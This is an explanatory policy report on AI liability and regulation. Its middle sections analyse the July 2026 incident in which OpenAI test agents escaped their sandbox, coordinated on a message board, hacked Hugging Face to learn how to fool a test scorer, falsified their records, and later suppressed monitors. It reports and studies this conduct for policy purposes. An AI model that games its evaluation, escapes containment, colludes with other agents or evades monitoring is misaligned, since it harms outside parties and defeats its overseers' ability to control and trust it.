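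| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus company's expected loss | Price plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company does best with the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a company that takes more care has a better chance of persuading a jury that it wasn't at fault. If juries accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would spend $50 million and escape liability, which is less than the $60 million that being careless would cost it. On the same numbers, though,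 negligence wouldn't get the company to buy the comprehensive programme even if juries demanded it, because that programme would cost $200 million and being careless would still cost $60 million.

After a disaster, a developer facing ruin in court may have a reason to take an even bigger risk that might earn enough to save it. Some disasters would also leave no court to sue in. As Weil says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), nobody can bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

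Weil would require developers to carry insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. To deploy a system, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself. The developer would then start paying for the risk at deployment, and the insurer, a more cautious company, would share the decision to deploy. This is fairly close to a licence, with the insurer in the regulator's place.

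No insurer could pay $10 trillion either, so an insurer would have the same reason as the developer to ignore most of the catastrophe. Many insurers don't want to cover even the ordinary risks of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful, because nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard in the 2010s. But insurers could ask for that because it was a known measure that customers could install, and no equivalent yet exists for misalignment.

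### When liability discourages useful models

The main objection to broad liability is that it could keep useful models off the market or make them less useful. A developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates. If it has to pay for all of the harm, it may withhold a model that would have benefited people overall.

Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability for everything a model enables would make the developer pay for the theft. He also describes a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves has a reason to make the model refuse far more often than it should.

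Weil would deal with this by subsidising useful AI development while still making developers pay for harm. Ramakrishnan doesn't think that would work at the level that matters, which is the individual answer. A grant to the company doesn't change what it stands to lose from a particular answer about medicine, and no government could subsidise each useful answer separately.

Broad strict liability could also be costly. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it would make people pay twice for protection, through their own health insurance and through higher prices that cover the developer's liability insurance. The extra cost might outweigh even a gain in safety.

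In *Where We Are Headed, Part II* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball argues more broadly that AI will become as basic to the economy as electricity, and that American law has largely shielded the suppliers of such technologies from liability for what their customers do. He expects that without a shield, lawyers will sue whichever company has the most money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight and in return get protection from liability for customers' misuse.

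Ball's and Ramakrishnan's objections are mainly to liability for misuse. Ball says xAI should be liable if a model it was testing internally copied itself out and began scamming people. Ramakrishnan's examples mostly involve people doing harm with a model that worked properly. Their objections are therefore much weaker against a rule limited to misaligned behaviour.

Courts applying such a rule would still have to distinguish misuse from misalignment. Ball imagines a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and a few of them start defaming competitors. A start-up built the agents on a model that another developer trained. A jury could reasonably find either that the company misused the agents or that the model went further than anyone wanted.

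### Real alignment and fewer visible failures

Even a developer that expected to pay for every harm would probably do too little alignment research. Weil explains in *The limits of liability* (2024) that such research is a public good, because discoveries are hard to keep secret and any number of companies can use them at once. The company that pays for the research therefore gets only part of the benefit. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies, and in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also considers putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

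The alignment work that liability makes profitable may be the wrong kind. Take the developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 million harm. It could train the model out of the behaviour that causes the smaller harm, which would halve the chance of that harm but not the chance of catastrophe. Or it could correct the model's underlying goal, which would halve the chance of catastrophe but not the chance of the smaller harm. The table shows what each option would save, ignoring the constitutional limit on punitive damages.

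| | Saving to society | Developer's saving, ordinary damages only | Developer's saving, punitive damages by Weil's formula | Developer's saving, punitive damages fixed at $90 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the smaller harm | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | about $4.5 billion |
| Halve the catastrophe | $5 billion | $500 million | $5 billion | $500 million |

Under ordinary damages, the developer has the right priorities but gets only a tenth of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. Weil's formula fully corrects this. If the smaller harm becomes half as likely, the formula doubles the award to $180 billion, so the developer gains nothing extra by making failures rarer without making the system safer.

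But a jury would have to know that the smaller harm had become less likely and that the catastrophe hadn't. If it kept awarding $90 billion, suppressing the smaller harm would save the developer nine times as much as fixing the underlying problem. The formula also fails if the developer eliminates the smaller harms, because then there is no case in which to award damages. Weil concedes that liability could push companies to eliminate these warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. For that reason, he wants juries to weigh the last fraction in his formula heavily. He suggests that they rely on experts' tests of the model, but the model may hide its abilities, and the tests would have to work even then.

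Liability can also discourage a developer from investigating its model's dangers. Ramakrishnan points out that an investigation creates evidence for people who later sue the company, and that proof that it knew of a danger can expose it to punitive damages. A developer may even prefer to let anyone download the model's weights, which is riskier than offering the model as an online service. An online service keeps records of what its model did, but if the weights are public, a victim may never be able to show which model was responsible.

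Liability is most useful for misaligned behaviour that happens fairly often, leaves evidence and does damage the developer can pay for, such as an agent stealing from customers or wrecking another company's database. It is less useful for a model that behaves well until it can do something irreversible, and a developer would have almost no financial reason to find out whether it had that kind of model or the other.

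Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about how much to rely on the courts. In 2024 he wrote a newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". By 2026, as dangerous capabilities emerged, he had concluded that governments urgently need rules that apply before harm occurs, and independent experts with the power to check that developers are investigating the risks. He also suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to look for a harm and disclose it, or that never hired outside investigators. Developers would then pay more for not investigating, but only after somebody had been hurt and had won in court.

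## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model on its own computers when agents running on that model broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a real test case for the debate over liability, which relies mostly on hypothetical companies and sums of money. Nobody had stolen the model, and OpenAI was entitled to run it. If the argument about misaligned systems is right, this sort of harm can happen even when a developer's weights are secure.

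### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking to run ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, with some help from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found security flaws that let them communicate with each other and reach the internet.

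OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that came out with it show how long the trouble had been building:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decide it can continue |
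| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI shuts down an internal service that agents had taken over |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity prompts OpenAI to investigate |
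| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

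According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The agents spent the following week attacking OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

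### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own report didn't give the number of attackers, but the company confirmed the figure to the press, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

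The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including Hugging Face's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. According to the investigators, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks without solving it within hours of finding each other. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and would fail them for cheating.

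In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating. The agents already had the answers and broke into Hugging Face to find out how cheating would be detected.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and the ones that reasoned the most tended to drive the attack.

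Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

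The investigation was limited in time and scope. OpenAI first planned to give the researchers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7–13 July and agreed not to examine the earlier episodes in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, and they received over a thousand transcripts of what agents had done and written.

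This makes their report good evidence about the agents' behaviour but weak evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which a court would want to know in a negligence case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, similarly complained to Mission Local that the report hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

### Rules that might have stopped it

Better weight security would have made no difference, since the weights never left OpenAI. Limits on outgoing data would also have done little, because breaking into a server may take only a few short messages. After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the prototype's weights and restricted access to them, but it did this to stop its own researchers from running the model.

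A rule requiring developers to test models before release would not have prevented the attack either, because it happened during such a test. The prototype wasn't a candidate for release, so a duty triggered by a planned release would not have applied to it. A testing rule that doesn't cover how companies run their tests could even increase the danger, by requiring more companies to run powerful models with the safeguards off.

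A rule about the tests themselves might have worked. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not use them on this evaluation. It later ran its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff on duty traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could require something similar of every developer.

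### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, requires them to report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the Hugging Face attack qualified. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require injury or other serious harm, so the attack could qualify only under the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

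They thought the agents might have been deceptive, but they didn't think public accounts settled the question. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to show, because the attack hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, so these doubts apply there too.

The law also does not cover deception during a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interpreted this exception as applying to the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading is more convincing. They argue that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether its models would cheat and attack a real company.

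On 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The detailed reports on the attack, which came out more than two weeks later, showed that agents had worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. This strengthens the case that there was deception, but the agents were trying to fool the scorer and not the staff, and it would still be hard to prove a material increase in catastrophic risk.

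A broader reporting duty might have helped before the attack. If developers had to report any model that reached the internet without permission, OpenAI's report on the late-May episode would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. But news of the episode would first have had to spread within OpenAI, where the people handling the July outage didn't grasp what the message board meant. State officials would then have had to understand the report and respond to it.

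Other reporting duties cover only parts of the event. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says that in Britain and the EU, a personal data breach is reportable even if no human carried out the attack. That duty normally falls on whoever holds the data, here the victim. Europe's separate rules for AI incidents may not cover an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and later asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

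### Hacking without a hacker

KQED's report suggests that the same attack by a foreign government would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions. The damage would have been the same, but someone would have intended it.

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI might still be liable under a provision on recklessly causing damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give a capable model a hacking task, turn off its safeguards and leave it with a link to the outside world.

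This provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional, and OpenAI intended its agents to have no access to Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues also cite the 1991 decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university and government computers without further direction from him. But Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. As of August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

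*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* considers whether the agents' intentions could be attributed to OpenAI under the rule for a person who orders his dog to attack someone. The law treats the attack as his because he wanted it to happen, so the rule would cover someone who built a robot to rob banks but not OpenAI. British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should also be a crime.

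A law against deliberate hacking gives a developer little reason to prevent accidental hacking. Legal uncertainty may give it slightly more. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a model's safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on, partly because such a record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. This could make companies think harder before a test, or they might just keep better records.

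### Claims for damages

Hugging Face would have an easier negligence case than the victims of Weil's phishing agent. It could point to the monitors that OpenAI left switched off, the alert in June, or the decision to resume testing two days after shutting down a compromised service. These all concern how OpenAI supervised the model, so a court could find OpenAI careless without asking whether anyone knew how to give the model better goals.

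Damages are harder to recover because negligence law limits claims for purely financial loss. Tech Policy Press proposes strict liability for advanced AI, but courts have usually applied it to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not data theft. The hacking statute lets victims sue, but only if it was violated, which again raises the problem of intent.

Under employment law, if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had supervised them. Extending that rule to AI agents would make the developer pay without proof of carelessness or intent. A court or legislature would first have to decide that an agent is enough like an employee for the rule to apply.

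A victim may also have reasons not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI's team, and his company joined an OpenAI programme that gives it access to the models for cyber defence. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he asked OpenAI for $100 million to help Hugging Face's community build defences, but in a public request rather than a lawsuit. If victims and developers do business together, developers may face fewer claims than the law allows.

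Negligence law was in force throughout and didn't prevent the attack. This doesn't show that liability has no effect, since nobody can count the attacks that companies' fear of lawsuits prevented.

### Governments respond

State governments acted first through general powers rather than AI laws. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month. Duball also noted reports of a federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

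California sued on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Neither claim seems to depend on whether anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face.

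The state also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which would mean little to OpenAI unless the court counted a great many violations. It also wants any profits from the practices, and court orders to change them. Those orders could matter most, because they would make the lawsuit work somewhat like regulation, forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models before another accident happens.

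No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesman pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards.

### Bad goals or a bad sandbox?

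Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the attack shows a company cutting corners rather than a machine going rogue. She thinks OpenAI's account also served as an advertisement, since a model that can hack a real company by accident must be very capable. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, likewise called OpenAI reckless for weakening the safeguards and then failing to watch closely enough to intervene.

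Klonick's reading is close to the view of AI as a "normal technology", which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have popularised. On that view, people can manage AI much as they manage other technologies, with standards, audits and liability.

She wrote a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and later reports partly support her. OpenAI missed warnings for six weeks and left its best monitors off. It found that in the same test, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Her remark that someone "left the door open" is less fair, since OpenAI had tested the environment and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

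But the reports also describe a problem that better security wouldn't have fixed. Cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and OpenAI says training reinforced some of the cheating. This is misalignment in a fairly plain sense, because OpenAI wanted agents that solved the tasks and got agents that would attack someone else's servers to get a passing score.

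The 100-fold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs many agents. Suppose OpenAI launches 20,000 agents and 5% of them, or 1,000, would try to compromise its infrastructure. A 100-fold reduction would still leave 10. In July, only one agent was needed to start the message board and one to find working passwords for Hugging Face.

Better alignment or better containment could have prevented this attack. Agents that stopped when a task proved impossible would have stayed in their environment, even if it had security gaps. With better supervision, staff could have caught the same agents before they reached Hugging Face. So the best explanation is that both alignment and containment failed, though people who accept this may still disagree about which to rely on as models improve.

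*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI provided some evidence for this in October, when it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. But no developer can yet prove that a model is aligned, so it would be rash to relax containment because a new model seems better behaved.

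The readings lead to different laws. Klonick wants mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies test, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. She objects to a bill that two members of Congress unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. She is right that this wouldn't have solved the problem in July, because OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time but for most of that period didn't know it needed to.

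Someone who sees the attack mainly as a failure of alignment would want limits on what developers may train or use internally until they have better evidence about a model's goals. OpenAI set itself a limit of this kind when it put its largest planned training run on hold to gather more evidence of alignment. If safety and alignment both failed, Klonick's rules are still worth having, and lawmakers can write most of them now. But they shouldn't assume that a sandbox strong enough to contain one model will contain the next.

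### How much one attack can prove

The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had turned off safeguards, allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and set many tasks that no model had ever solved. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent will misbehave. The more than 80 losses of control and METR's 44 incidents don't give a rate either, but together they make it hard to dismiss the July attack as a freak event.

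The attack is also a poor guide to how bad the next one will be. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen took some reassurance from the limited damage, and compares this to deciding that a cancer isn't serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. The damage was limited partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Agents with another aim, or in a hospital's network, might have done much more damage.

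In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra draws the opposite lesson, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. That depends on a forecast about future models, which a single attack can't confirm either. But she had read the agents' reasoning, and one of her team's findings gives some grounds for her worry. Whenever agents discussed falsifying their records, they aimed to fool the automated scorer. They weren't trying to hide from people, yet OpenAI still took nine days to find them.

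## What laws and bills require of AI developers

California is suing OpenAI under unfair business practice and public nuisance laws that are much older than AI. Legislators have also written rules specifically for frontier developers. Such a rule may concern who holds a model (an order to lock up the weights), what the model can do (a test of whether it can help design a virus), how people use it (a ban on mass surveillance), or what the model pursues (a duty to check whether it deceives its developer).

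A rule addresses misalignment directly only if it covers the goals a model pursues or behaviour that reveals them. Other rules may address it indirectly (a shutdown requirement limits how long a misaligned model can run) or not at all. It also matters whether a rule requires developers to reduce a risk or only to disclose it.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, combined security for model weights, a shutdown requirement and liability. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The shutdown requirement did not apply to stolen copies on other people's computers.

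The bill also barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for most internal purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm". This included mass casualties from weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did things that would be crimes if a person did them. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

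Most of this concerned what a model could do, but the reporting rule came close to addressing what a model pursued. A developer would have had to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way no user requested and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified. The limit on risk probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's test beforehand, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation. However, a court might have asked whether running that evaluation with the safeguards off was reasonable.

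Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people would use them in high-risk settings. That concern is sensible for a system that decides who gets a loan, but a misaligned research prototype can be dangerous before anyone uses it in a high-risk setting.

### What California requires now

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

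SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
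- evaded the control of its developer or user

The last item nearly describes misalignment, but it covers only cases where the damage is enormous. The July attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A model might do bad safety research unnoticed for two years and never cause an incident.

Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That phrase describes misaligned behaviour, and the requirement applies even to models used only inside the company.

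SB 53 mainly imposes a duty to disclose, because it sets no maximum level of risk. A developer must follow its own published framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so the promises in it are enforceable, but the developer chooses what to promise. If a company promises not to use a model internally until two outside teams have looked for signs of deception, it breaks the law if it uses the model after only one team has checked it. A company that promises only to "consider relevant evidence" could skip outside testing and still comply.

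Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every quarter, large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Employees who work on these risks can raise concerns through an anonymous internal channel, and the company must update them monthly on its investigation.

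California could still make the system stricter as it gains experience, for example by requiring audits. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), though lawmakers are still learning what such auditors do. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, says the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 also matter for AI governance elsewhere.

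### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *We're in the dumbest timeline*. She signed the act that month on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not include the prohibition.

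New York's law still differs from California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. They also have to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. But Kwon and Casper found no equivalent of California's whistleblower protection.

Under the shorter deadline, OpenAI's report on the late-May episode would have been due twelve days earlier, if the episode had counted as a reportable incident. The shorter deadline would have made no difference to the public for the attack itself, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after working out that its agents were responsible.

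Illinois followed in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315 (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*). Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the resulting law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the strongest of its kind in the country. But the law's definition of a reportable incident is no broader than California's, so an escape like the one in July might go unreported in Illinois too.

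### Europe's rules on loss of control

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, has such risk. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The duty to mitigate goes further than SB 53, which mostly requires developers to describe their practices and follow them.

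The accompanying code of practice explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but for companies that sign, the code largely determines what the act means in practice. Signatories have to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

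SB 53 is less explicit than the European rules about testing whether a model resists correction. A European regulator could ask a signatory what it had done to find this out, and testing only for dangerous knowledge of biology would not be an adequate answer.

The code also gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a spy copied the model's weights or the model copied them out itself.

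The weakness is that signatories define their own risk tiers and their own criteria for accepting risk. Kwon and Casper worry that a developer could classify its internal systems as low-risk and apply fewer safeguards to them, even though these models usually have more access and weaker restrictions than the ones customers get.

### Models that stay inside the company

Kwon and Casper's paper is mainly about internal deployment. They compared the European rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models for risks that include "scheming behavior" and loss of control. All of these measures target dangers that are likely to appear first inside a company, but Kwon and Casper found three gaps that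 could let an internal model escape scrutiny.

The California and New York laws are unclear about how they apply to models used only inside a company. A developer owes its main public report only when it "deploys" a model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party. It also has to review its risk assessment before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law explains how much use is extensive. OpenAI's research prototype is a hard case because hundreds of agents were running on it in July, but the company was testing the model rather than relying on it for work.

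The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a different problem with scope. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, even if they had not released a model. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban would therefore have little effect on a developer that never meant to release its model.

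The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and it exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a model that speeds up a company's commercial research doesn't qualify for the exemption. They also think that most internal models come under the rules once a company connects them to tools and other software, because the act then treats them as if they were on the market. Regulators have not yet tested this reading. Kwon and Casper say that Europe's incident rules cover an unreleased model if its developer has signed the code, but The Next Web was less sure after the July attack that the rules reached such a model.

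Timing is another gap. A regulator can ask for a test of each version of a customer product, but a company can change an internal model every day by training it on more of its own code or connecting it to another system. If a model gets 1% better at some dangerous task each day, no single change looks important, but after 90 days the model is nearly two and a half times as good. Under the state laws, the developer decides which changes are substantial enough to disclose, and otherwise the state waits for the next quarterly summary. The code of practice requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer also decides what is material.

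The last gap is that regulators can't request documents about models they don't know exist or from companies they don't know are covered. New York's register will identify the companies but not their internal models. The quarterly summaries omit the underlying test results, so officials can't independently check them. For a purely internal model, European regulators mostly get a general description of the company's safety process, because the detailed report on a model is due only when it goes on the market.

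Kwon and Casper say that internal use generates no signals that outsiders can see. This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew who was behind it. But that signal was the damage itself, and nobody outside OpenAI noticed the late-May episode, when there was still time to prevent the attack.

Lawmakers could narrow these gaps in several ways, but each has drawbacks. A law could apply whenever a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the right models, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of what its models do. The law could instead apply once a model's operation has used a certain amount of computing power. This is easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Regulators could also demand continuous records of changes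 instead of quarterly summaries, but they would need staff who could interpret the records.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The government would then know where to look, which Kwon and Casper say it doesn't know now. The disclosures alone wouldn't show whether a model was sabotaging the development work.

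### Federal approval without a licensing law

Until mid-2026, the Trump administration mostly tried to hold back AI regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the administration's focus on winning the AI race against China with President Biden's emphasis on risk and safety, and notes that states kept passing laws anyway. At the beginning of June, President Trump issued the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the order came out a day before OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules.

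The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that a licensing system developed in practice.

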